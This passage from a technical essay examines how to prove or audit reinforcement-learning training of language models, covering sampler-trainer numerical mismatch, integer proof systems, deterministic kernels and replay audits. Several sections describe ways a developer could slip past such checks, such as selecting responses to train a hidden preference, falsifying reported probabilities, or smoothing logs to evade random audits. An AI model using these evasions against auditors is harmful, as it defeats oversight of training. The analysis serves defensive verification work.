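Nonlinear functions can distort the model far more than multiplications do. Yoon and colleagues replaced each nonlinear function with a table of 65,536 precomputed values. In one normalization layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the inputs to the inverse square root ranged from 0 to about 65,461, so neighboring table entries were almost exactly 1 apart, and 66% of the inputs were assigned to the entry for zero. The model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose about 1,500-fold. Tables with 16.8 million entries for this type of function restored almost all of the original quality.

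Even the repaired integer models compute different next-token distributions from the originals. With 16-bit weights and activations, the average KL divergence from the BF16 model to the integer one was between 0.0027 and 0.015 nats per token, depending on the model and the text. With 12 bits, it was between 0.03 and 0.76. Ordinary vLLM and FSDP differed by an average of only 0.0008 nats in the distillation experiment. This comparison is rough because the models differ, and Yoon and colleagues scored existing text collections instead of sampled answers. They also left some operations, such as the attention scores, in floating point, so a complete integer model could diverge more from the original.

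The same weights therefore give three distributions: the sampler's *q*, the trainer's *p* and the integer model's. On this evidence, *q* and *p* are closer to each other than the integer model's is to either. Solberg's fully integer model shows the same kind of gap. Its top token matches the BF16 model's at 86.3% of positions.

### Proving a computation that nobody ran

Most proof systems for machine learning already use a relation that does not exactly describe what the developer ran. *Bionetta*, for example, writes the usual relation as *y* ≈ *f*(*x*; θ), where a strict definition would use an equals sign, and then encodes it in integers. This approximation can be reasonable. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, 16-bit integer models kept the accuracy of the originals on two multiple-choice benchmarks, and an auditor who cares about benchmark accuracy may not care about the last digits of a log-probability.

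*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system that proves that no small change to an input can alter a classifier's decision, without revealing the classifier's weights. Zhong and colleagues state that the proof covers only the whole-number version of the robustness check and does not show that the floating-point model is robust. In their tests, PANDA confirmed every robustness claim that the original algorithm confirmed. Its computed bounds mostly differed from the original's by a few percent or less, but by 12.6% on one tiny network with 8-bit precision. They measured these differences on particular inputs and have no proof that the differences stay small.

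According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), rounding errors are large enough to invalidate many safety proofs that treat a network's numbers as exact.

Whether an approximation is good enough depends on the claim. Small errors rarely change a benchmark score much, because the score averages over thousands of answers. The sampling claim concerns individual tokens, and each one must match exactly. Proving the claim for an integer model proves nothing about tokens that a floating-point engine drew, so Solberg requires the server to run the integer function when it answers the client.

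### One random number, two tokens

The sampler and the trainer load the same weights and usually differ by only a few percent on a token, but the cumulative rule shows why they can't be treated as one function. Suppose only tokens A and B can come next, and the seed gives *u* = 0.65.

- The sampler has *P*(A) = 0.70. Since 0.65 is below 0.70, it picks A.
- The trainer has *P*(A) = 0.60. Since 0.65 is above 0.60, the same rule picks B.

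If the relation uses the trainer's distribution, the developer must show that the rule selects A, but it selects B. So a developer who committed to the right weights, used the required random number and ran the sampler correctly still cannot produce a proof that the verifier accepts. This breaks completeness but not soundness, since no false claim passes.

No rule for turning random numbers into tokens can remove the problem. The sampler picks A in 70% of draws and the trainer would pick it in 60%, so they must differ in at least 10% of draws. The cumulative rule reaches that minimum here, because the two disagree only when *u* falls between 0.60 and 0.70.

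Real gaps are smaller, but responses are long. In a training run on many kinds of hardware, Fanucci and El Hassani (2026), in *Gumbel Substitution*, found that 1.21% of tokens differed from the trainer's own choice. If every token carries this risk independently, the chance that a 1,000-token response agrees throughout is

$$(1 - 0.0121)^{1000} \approx 5 \times 10^{-6}$$

or about 5 in a million. Half of all responses would already contain a mismatch after 57 tokens.

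The independence assumption is too simple, because mismatches concentrate where the model gives several tokens similar probabilities. A response with few such positions would be more likely to match in full, and a developer with uniform hardware might see fewer mismatches. But the 1.21% comes from a drawing rule that makes the two programs agree more often. In laboratory tests, the cumulative rule produced 2.1 to 2.6 times as many mismatches. At 2.1 times the rate, the chance of full agreement falls below one in 100 billion.

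More precise arithmetic would help only if it made disagreements between the two programs extremely rare. For a single 1,000-token response to pass with 99% probability, they may disagree on at most about one token in 100,000. For a batch of 1,024 such responses, the limit is about one token in 100 million.

The developer could also ask for new seeds and resample until a response passes, which would take about 200,000 attempts per response at a pass rate of 5 in a million. This would also change the distribution the model learns from. With one-token responses in the example above, the sampler and the trainer agree on A for 60% of random numbers and on B for 30%. A would therefore make up two-thirds of the responses that pass, compared with 70% under the sampler and 60% under the trainer.

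Choosing a different function for the relation only changes where the failure occurs. The table shows whether the results of an ordinary GPU run satisfy the relation, assuming the run records every detail that affects the bits, such as the batch size.

| Function in the relation | Sampler's tokens | Trainer's new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sampler's | Pass | Fail |
| Trainer's | Fail | Pass |
| Integer model | Fail | Fail |

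The new weights fail in two rows because the relation requires an exact match, and a gradient computed with different arithmetic gives slightly different numbers.

### Probabilities without sampling

The developer could drop the random number and prove the easier claim that the listed tokens have a certain probability under the committed model. Every response has a probability, so an honest developer can always produce this proof. The verifier can check it, and the update formula needs these probabilities.

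Proving the probability that the model assigns to a response does not show that the model generated it. The developer could have written the response by hand, copied it from another model, or sampled a hundred responses and kept the one with the preferred wording. The proof would give the correct probability in each case.

This matters because the policy gradient depends on how often each token appears. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4, and both tokens earn the same advantage of 1. The score of A with respect to its own logit is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the score of B with respect to the same logit is −0.6. With honest sampling the average update to A's logit is

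$$0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times (-0.6) = 0$$

as it should be when neither token is better. If the developer submits only A's, the average is 0.4, and training makes A more likely at every step. Every probability in the proof is still correct.

A statistical test could catch this crude version, because honest sampling gives an average log-probability of −0.67 in this example, while a list of A's gives −0.51. The test would not catch a developer who submits A 60% of the time but picks the positions where A leads to the behavior they want. Preventing that requires random numbers that the developer cannot choose, which brings back the completeness problem.

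### What one commitment fixes

A commitment to the weights fixes their values, but "the model" in the sampling and update claims also includes the arithmetic that turns the weights into probabilities. In Sable, the verifier therefore checks both a published commitment to the weights and a published digest of all the remaining constants, including the scales and lookup tables.

The textbook relation could keep its single weight commitment and contain two programs, the sampler's for the tokens and the trainer's for the gradient. Honest runs would pass, but the statement would no longer describe on-policy training, because the tokens would come from *q* while the gradient uses log *p*. Without a correction, the proof would accurately certify an update that contains drift. The prover would also have to prove both floating-point programs, with the overhead described above.

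A single weight commitment also requires the sampler to hold the trainer's current weights. When the sampler and trainer run at the same time, the relation needs a separate commitment to the sampler's older weights. In Fanucci and El Hassani's open network, independent operators choose which saved version of the model they sample from, so the trainer does not know which weights produced a response.

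### Conditions for a usable relation

A replacement for the textbook relation has to accept honest runs. A batch can contain millions of tokens, so a check that wrongly fails on one token in 10,000 would reject nearly every honest batch. The relation therefore has to either describe exactly what the sampler did or tolerate the small differences that hardware produces in honest runs.

The relation also has to exclude cheating. Without that requirement, accepting honest runs is easy, as the claim that covers only probabilities shows. The seed has to come from outside the developer's control, and the rounding steps need range checks. The relation also has to determine which responses belong in the batch, because a developer could otherwise generate many valid ones and train only on those that suit a hidden purpose. Any tolerance for differences between honest runs gives a cheating developer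 some of the same freedom to choose.

Finally, the proof has to certify the function that matters to the person relying on it. A developer could train on a GPU, rerun the whole step in an integer model and produce a complete and sound proof of the rerun. If the developer then released the weights from the GPU run, the proof would not certify them.

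## Proving the update alone, with the tokens taken as given

The simplest replacement for the textbook relation drops the claim about sampling. The developer commits to a batch of responses, together with their rewards and the probabilities that the sampler reported, and proves only that the new weights follow from this batch. The statement doesn't depend on where the tokens came from, so a numerical mismatch between sampler and trainer cannot make an honest developer's proof fail.

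### The update-only relation

The public statement contains:

- commitments to the old weights θ and optimizer averages *o*, and to the new ones, θ′ and *o*′
- a commitment to the batch *B*, which holds the token numbers, the reward and the sampler's reported log-probabilities for every response
- the declared program Π, which specifies the loss with its correction rule, the optimizer settings and the arithmetic

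The witness holds the committed values and the random numbers behind the commitments. The relation requires that the values match their commitments and that

$$(\theta', o') = \mathrm{Update}_\Pi(\theta, o, B)$$

The update function turns the rewards into advantages and runs the model on the committed tokens to get *p*. It then applies the correction with the reported *q*, computes the gradient and takes an optimizer step. All of this uses the arithmetic that Π specifies.

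Take a toy model whose only weights are the three logits 2, 1 and 0 from the softmax example. The batch holds one response, consisting of the second token, with an advantage of 1 and a reported probability of 0.25. Π is REINFORCE with a weight of *p*/*q* capped at 2, followed by a plain gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1. The model gives the token a probability of 0.245, so its weight is 0.98, and the new logits are

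$$(2,\ 1,\ 0) + 0.1 \times 0.98 \times (-0.665,\ 0.755,\ -0.090) = (1.935,\ 1.074,\ -0.009)$$

Only these new weights satisfy the relation, wherever the token came from.

An ordinary GPU trainer would still fail an exact check, so the developer has to continue from the weights that Π's arithmetic produces. The proved program then becomes the real trainer. This can widen the gap between trainer and sampler, since on a rough comparison an integer model differs more from its BF16 original than vLLM does from FSDP. A developer who moves the update into integers but leaves the sampler in BF16 therefore probably needs a correction for the gap more than before.

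### What fine-tuning proofs already cover

Proofs of ordinary fine-tuning nearly prove this relation. The supervised loss on a given text is the REINFORCE loss with an advantage of 1 for every token, so a prover can extend the proof by multiplying each token's loss by its committed advantage. A capped importance weight adds a table lookup for the exponential and a range check for the cap.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built one such system, *zkLoRA*, now known as VeriLoRA. Like *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, it proves fine-tuning done with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each original weight matrix and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, and training changes only those two. At rank 8, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 65,536 trainable weights instead of 16.8 million.

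| | VeriLoRA | *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* |
|---|---|---|
| What the proof covers | Forward pass, backward pass, update | The same, plus the choice of training examples |
| Optimizer | Plain gradient descent | AdamW |
| Model size | 3 to 13 billion weights | Not reported |
| Proving time per step | 122 to 249 seconds | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds |
| Examples per step | 1 | 64 |
| Hardware | One GPU with 80 GB | 2 to 4 GPUs with 80 GB each |

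VeriLoRA's times exclude the commitments, which took another 156 to 554 seconds. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), one of whom also worked on VeriLoRA, measured the system again in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. In their runs, a step on a model with 13 billion weights and 2,048 tokens of text took 327 seconds, and verification took 14 to 31% of the proving time. Verification took less than four seconds in the original tests.

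Reinforcement learning needs far larger batches than one example. If each response needs a separate proof of this size, proving a single training step on 512 responses of 2,048 tokens would take about 46 hours on one GPU. The 30-billion-weight run that compared vLLM with VeXact used 512 responses per step, each up to ten times as long. Proofs can run in parallel, but longer responses take more time to prove. Xia and colleagues found that opening the commitments to the fixed weights took about 12 seconds at any length, while opening those to intermediate values grew from 6.7 seconds at 64 tokens to 67.7 seconds at 2,048.

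The lower figures for *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* are hard to interpret without knowing the size of the model. At face value, 16.8 seconds for 64 examples is 0.26 seconds per example, over a thousand times less than VeriLoRA took in the 327-second run. A smaller model or a more efficient proof system could each explain part of the gap, but readers can't tell from the published description. These figures need independent measurement before anyone plans a system around them.

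Its design is still useful as a template. Before training, the developer publishes a commitment to the whole dataset and hashes of the starting weights and the training settings. Each step's proof shows that the batch came from the dataset and links the hash of the weights before the step to the hash of the weights after it. Combining the proofs of 10,000 steps into one took 8.7 minutes on four GPUs. Because the hashes form a chain, nobody can skip or reorder a step without breaking it.

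### How exact an accepted update is

VeriLoRA works on a quantized model. Its lookup tables have 65,536 entries each, and it splits the input of each exponential in the softmax into five digits, each with its own table. Within the proof, the result of a step is therefore exactly defined once the training examples are chosen.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* also uses whole numbers but accepts a range of results. It replaces the update equation with inequalities, so that each coordinate may differ from the equation's value by a tolerance

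$$\tau = \delta_{\mathrm{softmax}} + \varepsilon_{\mathrm{fixed\ point}}$$

where the first term is the allowed error of the approximate softmax and the second covers rounding. The default for the first term is 0.003. Its soundness claim holds only within these tolerances.

A tolerance of 0.003 may be too loose for this equation, which gives the new weights. AdamW typically changes a weight by about the learning rate in one step, and Fanucci and El Hassani trained with a learning rate of 0.000002. If the tolerance applies directly to the weights, it is as large as 1,500 of those steps, so a developer could skip or reverse the update and stay within the allowed range. Fanucci and El Hassani deliberately altered the learning rate and an optimizer constant, and the proofs failed as they should. But the proof compares those constants with the published settings separately, so this test doesn't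 show how much freedom the tolerance leaves.

A workable design could allow an error in the softmax but still require the exact optimizer step that follows from the approximate gradient. The developer would have to state the tolerance relative to the size of an update. The paper does not make clear which reading its implementation follows.

Precision is a second difficulty at small learning rates. With 14 binary digits after the point, the default here, the smallest possible change to a weight is about 0.00006. An update of 0.000002 rounds to zero, so the proof would be valid but the model would learn nothing. With 20 digits, the smallest change is about 0.000001, and the same update rounds to twice that amount. The paper suggests 20 digits for larger models, to keep AdamW stable, and reinforcement learning may need more.

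### Choosing the responses

Even with an exact update, the proof does not establish how the developer obtained the batch. Suppose a model solves half of its problems and mentions a particular brand in half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Honest training leaves the brand's frequency unchanged on average, because the reward does not depend on whether an answer mentions the brand.

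The developer now draws extra answers and submits a group of four, with two right answers that mention the brand and two wrong ones that don't. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers get an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1. Consider the position where the model either names the brand or not, each with probability 0.5. For the logit of the brand's name, the score is 0.5 in the answers that name it and −0.5 in the others. Multiplying by the advantages gives

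$$1 \times 0.5 = 0.5, \qquad (-1) \times (-0.5) = 0.5$$

so all four answers make the brand more likely. Finding such a group takes 11 draws on average instead of 4. The rewards are correct, the model really did write every answer, and the update follows from the batch by the declared formula. The proof is sound, yet the developer has trained a preference that the declared reward doesn't contain.

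Selection also happens for ordinary engineering reasons. Fanucci and El Hassani train on groups of 16 responses and skip any group whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.24. With rewards of 0 and 1, this skips only groups whose rewards are all equal, and their advantages are zero anyway. With partial scores, it also skips some groups that would have changed the weights. The developer can include a rule like this in Π, but the proof can show that the developer applied it correctly only if the commitment also covers the skipped groups.

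### Trusting the reported probabilities

In the relation, the sampler's *q* is just a number in the batch. Whoever reports *q* influences how much weight their own tokens get in the update, and the proof would still verify if the reported value were false.

How much this matters depends on who runs the sampler. A developer that runs both programs in its own data center has little reason to deceive itself, although an outsider still has to trust it. In the open network that Fanucci and El Hassani describe, the operators who report the probabilities get paid for their responses, so they have an interest in the outcome. The trainer can't check the reports, because that would require the operator's exact arithmetic and weights.

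Within this relation, the developer can avoid relying on unverified reports of *q* only by choosing an update that doesn't use *q*, such as uncorrected REINFORCE, but then the drift toward the sampler's distribution returns.

### What further commitments add

A richer batch record narrows what a developer can change later, and several additions cost little compared with proving the model's computation.

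The record can include a hash of the weights that the sampler loaded. The verifier then knows the age the developer claims for those weights, and the proof can compute the trainer's probability under them, which the discrepancy-lag correction needs. But the update proof does not show that the sampler used these weights. If the developer does not control the sampler's operators, the hash is another unverified report.

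The record should include the sampling settings so that the trainer can apply the same top-p cutoff as the sampler. Even then, the two programs may include different tokens within the cutoff. Fanucci and El Hassani avoid this by sampling at a temperature of 1 with no cutoff.

Besides the token numbers, the record needs a mask that marks which tokens the model generated. When the model calls a tool, the tool's output appears between the model's tokens, and training on that output would teach the model to imitate the tool.

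The most valuable addition is a record of every response the developer sampled, including those it did not train on. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* solves the corresponding problem for fixed data. A public random seed picks the examples from the committed dataset, and anyone can recompute the choice. In a private mode, the proof shows that each hidden example belongs to the dataset, which added about 6% to the proving time. The same method works for the prompts in reinforcement learning, since they exist before training starts, but not for the responses, because each batch of them depends on the weights that the previous step produced.

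For the responses, the developer can commit to the new weights, take the prompts from the seed, and then commit to a fixed number of numbered responses per prompt. The program Π states which of them enter the update, so the developer can't discard committed responses after seeing how the update turns out. But it could still have drawn 11 responses and committed to only 4, since the commitment doesn't show that no others existed. Ruling that out requires some control over how the sampler draws its tokens.

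The update relation as stated takes the rewards as given, but the developer can add a proof that the scoring rule produced them, which is the easiest of the three claims to prove. This prevents the developer from inventing rewards. The developer can still select which answers to train on, since the four chosen answers in the brand example had correct rewards.

### Certifying only the finished model

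A more radical alternative is to prove nothing about the training and test the result. zkLLMPoT, the system by Liang and colleagues, certifies the loss of a committed model on text that an auditor chooses. The order of the steps matters:

1. The auditor fixes the loss function and the range of values it will accept.
2. The trainer fixes the circuit that computes this loss and commits to the weights.
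3. The auditor chooses the test sequences.
4. The trainer computes the loss on them and proves that the value is correct.
5. The auditor checks the proof and whether the value lies in the accepted range.

This order protects the test only once. After that, the trainer has seen the sequences, so the auditor needs new ones for each later version of the model. An outsider who receives the proof also has to trust that the auditor chose the sequences after the commitment and didn't share them beforehand.

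For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 512 tokens of text, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds. Committing to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds but is done only once per model. Proving takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, and verification stays below half a second. These times are sums of separate benchmarks for the main operations, run on synthetic numbers of the right dimensions, so a complete proof of a real model could take longer. The proving time doesn't depend on the number of training steps, which is the main advantage over proving updates.

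The test also tolerates small differences in arithmetic. Like the update proofs, it runs on an integer copy of the weights. Liang and colleagues cite published results in which adapting a model to biomedical text lowered its loss on that text from 1.32 to 0.99. The average gap between a 16-bit integer model and its original was at most 0.015 nats in experiments by Yoon and colleagues, which is small next to that drop of 0.33. An auditor can therefore set a range that an honest trainer will meet even if its own floating-point evaluation gives a slightly different loss.

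In the same results, adaptation raised the loss on the original kind of text from 1.19 to 1.63. An auditor who tests only the new domain would miss this, because the certificate covers only the chosen sequences. The proof also doesn't show which data the trainer used, whether it followed the declared method, or whether it used reinforcement learning at all. A developer who had trained in the brand preference could pass any test for something else, but an auditor who suspects such a preference can test for it directly, which no proof of the update allows. The auditor can also require a comparison with an earlier committed model to show that the new one improved.

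However, loss on given text is a poor measure of what reinforcement learning usually aims at, because the training rewards answers that the model generates itself. If the auditor supplies only the problems and the developer returns the answers, a proof of the answers' probabilities again doesn't show that the model wrote them, so the developer could submit correct solutions from a stronger model. Measuring the success of reinforcement learning this way therefore requires a sampling claim for the test answers, even when the proof leaves out the training run.

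## Making sampling and training use one arithmetic

A proof of the update alone can't show that the model wrote the tokens it learned from. The textbook relation does cover this, and honest developers fail it only because their sampler and trainer compute different functions. So another option is to keep the textbook relation and change the software. The developer picks one exactly defined function *F*, which takes the weights and the text so far and returns a next-token distribution, and makes both programs compute it:

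$$y = \mathrm{Sample}(F_\theta,\ x,\ \text{seed}), \qquad (\theta', o') = \mathrm{Update}(F_\theta,\ o,\ y,\ r)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the response, *r* its reward and *o* the optimizer's averages. In the example where the seed gave *u* = 0.65, the sampler picked A but the trainer's distribution selected B. If both programs give A a probability of 0.70, both select A and the honest proof passes. With the same arithmetic, the mismatch ratio *k* is 1 for every token, so the trainer needs no caps or centering. Anyone who can evaluate *F* can also recompute *q* instead of trusting the reported value.

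Whether *F* uses floating-point numbers or integers largely determines how an outsider can check the result. Yoon and colleagues estimated that proving one token of a 14-billion-weight model in floating point would take about 67 days, so in practice someone has to check a floating-point *F* by rerunning it. A proof system can handle an integer *F*, but then the sampler has to run the integer model.

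### Matching two floating-point programs

Thinking Machines Lab compared three reinforcement learning runs on a set of math problems, starting from a Qwen2.5-VL model with about 8 billion weights. The first run did not correct for the mismatch. Its reward collapsed partway through, and the loss and the KL divergence between sampler and trainer both spiked around step 318. The second run corrected for the mismatch with importance weights and trained smoothly, with a divergence of around 0.001 and occasional spikes. In the third, the sampler and trainer produced identical bits, so the divergence was exactly zero throughout, and training was also smooth. Since the second and third runs both worked, the comparison is no evidence that matching trains a better model, though only the third run satisfies the textbook relation.

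Other groups have since built matched pairs from widely used programs. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes an open-source run on Qwen3-1.7B in which vLLM matches TorchTitan, a trainer from the PyTorch project, bit for bit. PyTorch's *torch.compile for TorchTitan RL* (2026) lists this parity as a shipped feature. LMSYS set matched training as a goal for SGLang in 2025. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists Miles, a framework from RadixArk, among the systems that reach bit-identical results. VeXact also reaches bit-identical results for FSDP.

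vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) pairs vLLM with Megatron inside SkyRL, an open-source training library. It has two components. One is shared model code with aligned, batch-invariant kernels. The other is an execution contract, which specifies and enforces the details that affect rounding in both programs. A relation that refers to a floating-point function would need a similar list in its public statement.

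#### Adding in the same order on any number of GPUs

Large models add a complication, because the sampler usually splits each layer across several GPUs while FSDP computes whole layers on one. Zhang and colleagues solve this by fixing the brackets of every sum in advance, in the shape of a tree. Take the numbers 1230, 4, 4 and 4 again, on a machine that keeps three significant digits. The tree adds the first two numbers, then the last two, then the two results:

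- One GPU does all three additions and gets 1230, 8 and finally 1240.
- Two GPUs each add one pair, then combine 1230 and 8 to get 1240.
- Four GPUs hold one number each and exchange them in the same pairs, which again gives 1240.

The researchers put these kernels into vLLM and FSDP and trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on school math problems, with the sampler spread over four GPUs. The divergence between the two programs stayed at zero. The trained model solved 73% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 68% with batch-invariant kernels alone and 60% with ordinary ones. The tree needs extra temporary storage, and the matrix kernel reached only about 63% of the throughput of NVIDIA's library.

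#### Keeping the fast kernels

Much of the slowdown in deterministic modes comes from running the same conservative kernel on every batch. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's model family, describes a way to reduce this slowdown in attention. One kernel computes each sequence on a single core, which is efficient while there are enough sequences to fill the GPU. If a GPU has 100 cores and 230 sequences to process, 30 sequences remain after two full rounds, which would leave 70 cores idle. A second kernel therefore spreads each remaining sequence over several cores, but adds the numbers in the same order as the first.

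DeepSeek's engineers also made the backward pass repeatable, which matters for the update claim. DeepSeek's attention kernel gives each core its own gradient buffer and sums the buffers in a fixed order, instead of using atomic adds. The report lists bitwise alignment between training and inference as a design goal and describes the overhead of batch-invariant decoding as negligible, but it gives no throughput figures for these kernels.

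Xin and colleagues observe that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. The batch affects the result only because the engine uses the batch size to choose kernels and their settings. Their system, Detent, analyzes the code that makes these choices, finds the few values through which the batch can influence them, and fixes those values before serving starts. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it finds nine such values. Detent tests different settings on sample traffic and keeps the fastest.

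A trainer that uses Detent's kernels and settings matched every log-probability of the sampled tokens in a 100-step run on Llama-3.1-8B. With ordinary SGLang and a standard trainer, only 1.0 to 47.7% of the tokens matched. In a separate GRPO test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model in BF16, the ordinary run's reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500. The Detent run reached 0.843 by step 600 but took 18% more time per token. These results agree with the VeXact experiments, which used different matching software.

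The extra time that each set of kernels adds to inference varies widely.

| Kernels | Results identical across | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Batch sizes | 62% |
| LMSYS | Batch sizes, on up to two GPUs | 34% on average |
| Zhang and colleagues | Batch sizes, and one to eight GPUs per layer | 22–63% |
| Xin and colleagues | Batch sizes, with the hardware and settings fixed | 4–17% |

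These figures come from different models and workloads, so the table is only a rough ranking. In Xin and colleagues' tests, which included heavy traffic on four GPUs, SGLang's deterministic mode took between 1.59 and 6.34 times as long per token as the ordinary engine. Some of the worst ratios came from servers whose queues kept growing. Detent's speed depends on how well its settings fit the traffic. On one workload of long documents, settings tuned for chat were 4.17 times slower than the best settings.

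The developer also has to commit to the settings along with the weights, before anyone draws the seed. Otherwise it could try several settings with the known seed and keep the response it preferred. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Detent's tuner can choose among about 1.6 million permitted combinations. Many give identical bits, but some add numbers in a different order and can produce different text from the same seed. A relation that records the batch size as private data would likewise let the developer try different batch sizes and choose a response.

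### FP16 and routing replay

Some methods reduce the mismatch with much less overhead, but don't remove it. The simplest is to sample and train in FP16 instead of BF16. FP16's rounding steps are eight times smaller, but it covers a much narrower range of values.

Sources disagree about how much returning to FP16 helps. *Defeating the trainer-generator* reports that Qi and colleagues showed in 2025 that it eliminates the problem, while Xin and colleagues describe the same work as narrowing the gap. Both can be right, because training can be stable even when the inference engine and the trainer still compute slightly different values.

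A small remaining gap is still too large for an exact proof. Suppose FP16's smaller rounding steps cut the 1.21% rate of differing tokens in Fanucci and El Hassani's network by the same factor of eight, to about 0.15%. The chance that a 1,000-token response agrees throughout would then be

$$(1 - 0.0015)^{1000} \approx 0.22$$

This is far better than 5 in a million, but about 800 responses in a batch of 1,024 would still fail. The calculation is only illustrative, since their network mixed many types of hardware and its errors may not shrink in proportion to the rounding step.

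With routing replay, the sampler of a mixture-of-experts model records which experts it used for each token in each layer, and the trainer uses the same experts instead of choosing its own. This removes the sudden jumps that occur when two experts have nearly equal scores. The rest of the arithmetic still differs, so the model should at best behave like a dense one. Yu, Zhao and colleagues measured a typical log-odds difference about a third as large for a dense model.

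In a proof, the recorded routing would be another unverified input from the sampler. For a model that uses four experts in each of 24 layers, the record holds 96 choices per token. A dishonest developer could alter some of them to steer the gradient, unless the relation also checks that the recorded experts had the highest scores. But an exact check would fail wherever the two programs rank the experts differently, which is the problem replay was supposed to avoid.

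### Checking by running the step again

If the sampler and trainer compute the same floating-point function, bit for bit, an auditor can verify a training step without cryptographic proofs by rerunning it and comparing the results. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) built such an audit for LoRA fine-tuning that a provider performs for a client.

1. During training, the provider publishes a hash of the record of every step. At regular intervals it also saves a checkpoint with the complete training state, including the optimizer's averages, the random-number state and the position in the data.
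2. When training ends, the provider seals the records so that it can't change them later.
3. The auditor then picks steps at random.
4. For each chosen step, the auditor loads the last checkpoint before it, reruns the training up to that step and compares the results with the records.

This requires training to be repeatable bit for bit. In separate experiments on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 steps exactly in BF16. A complete audit of a model with 7 billion weights detected that a provider had reported a false size for one weight update.

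Unlike a proof of every step, a random audit can miss cheating. If the auditor checks 10 of 200 steps, the chance of picking a particular bad step is 5%. With five bad steps, the chance of picking at least one is 23%, and with ten it is 41%. The chance of catching a bad step is somewhat higher, because the auditor also reruns the steps between the checkpoint and the chosen step.

To catch more bad steps, Xia and colleagues checked steps with unusual loss changes or update sizes more often. The method flagged 9 of 15 altered learning rates as suspicious, but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. With enough checks for a 90% chance of hitting a bad step, it cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, but raised it by 38% when no skipped updates were flagged. The provider also supplies the loss changes and update sizes, and could smooth them to hide bad steps.

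Auditing reinforcement learning this way would also require repeating the sampling. Xin and colleagues tested that separately by replaying 512 responses, sampled at temperature 1 with fixed seeds, in different batches. Every response matched bit for bit. Combining this with replayed updates would let an auditor check a whole step, using roughly as much compute as the step itself.

The auditor would need compatible hardware and, unlike the verifier of a zero-knowledge proof, would have to see the weights, rollouts and checkpoints. Verde (2025) and OVT (2024), both cited by Xia and colleagues, combine deterministic execution with optimistic verification, which accepts a result unless someone disputes it and reruns the computation if they do. Solberg notes that such schemes need at least one honest party with access to the weights.

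OVT was designed for auditors whose GPU model differs from the trainer's. The trainer computes in higher precision than it needs and then rounds each result to the target precision. Rounding alone doesn't always remove hardware differences. If the trainer's GPU gets 0.12349 and the auditor's gets 0.12351, rounding to three decimals gives 0.123 and 0.124. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded values close to a boundary, and the auditor follows the log. Most values aren't near a boundary and need no entry. Hawkeye (2026) instead reproduces the matrix multiplications of NVIDIA GPUs exactly on an ordinary processor, so an auditor could check them without owning the same GPU.

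### An integer model that the server has to run

Sable, Solberg's proof system, defines an integer version of a language model and requires the server to generate its answers with the integer version. Matrix products take 8-bit inputs, values passed between layers have 24 bits, and tables replace the nonlinear functions. A deterministic program converts an ordinary BF16 model to this version.

Integer addition gives the same sum in any order as long as nothing overflows, so the batch size, choice of kernel and number of GPUs can't change the result. If the sampler and the trainer both run the integer model, they match without the engineering that two floating-point programs would need.

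On one GPU, Sable proves Qwen2.5-32B's computation on a 4,096-token sequence in 92.5 seconds, and that of the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B in 84.7 seconds. Proving four such sequences for Qwen2.5-32B takes 253 seconds. A single sequence of the same total length, 16,384 tokens, takes 398 seconds because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens with Sable's own inference engine.

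Integer arithmetic reduces accuracy somewhat. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chooses a different top token than the BF16 model at 13.7% of positions. Its perplexity on WikiText-2, which consists of encyclopedia text, is 8.3% higher, equivalent to an extra loss of 0.08 nats per token. Solberg attributes about a third of the gap to the 8-bit vectors that attention compares. On the two Qwen3 models, accuracy stayed within 1.6 percentage points of BF16 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a test of school math problems. As with quantized models generally, individual answers change more than overall test scores do.

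Anthropic built a similar system called FlashProve around the same time. The table follows Solberg's comparison of the two.

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen models with 30 to 32 billion weights | Llama 4 Maverick, with 400.7 billion weights, of which a token uses 16.15 billion |
| Longest text | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| What one proof covers | Every generated token, random sampling and the stopping rule | By default, one most-probable next token |
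| Hides the weights | No | Yes |
| Proof size | 106 to 477 MiB | About 18.8 MB |
| Positions where the top token differs from the 16-bit model | 13.7% | 6.8 and 9.4% on two sets of text |

FlashProve can also check every token of a stored reply, but under a looser rule than requiring the most probable token. It doesn't verify random sampling, which reinforcement learning needs because the gradient assumes random draws from the model. A reply that the server cut short also passes as a shorter reply. But FlashProve's protocol hides the weights, and its developers checked the security argument by machine. Per token and active weight, Sable takes about as long as FlashProve on dense models and 6 to 11 times as long on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Solberg, who developed a competing system, wrote this comparison, but it also lists the points where FlashProve is ahead.

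### What reinforcement learning would add

#### Gradients through whole numbers

The trainer has to differentiate *F*, but an integer function is flat almost everywhere. At a scale of 256, weights of 0.37 and 0.371 both become 95, so the difference doesn't affect the output and the derivative is zero. Developers who train quantized models usually compute the gradient as if rounding left numbers unchanged. A relation for reinforcement learning would therefore have to specify the backward pass as a second integer function, with its own rounding rules.

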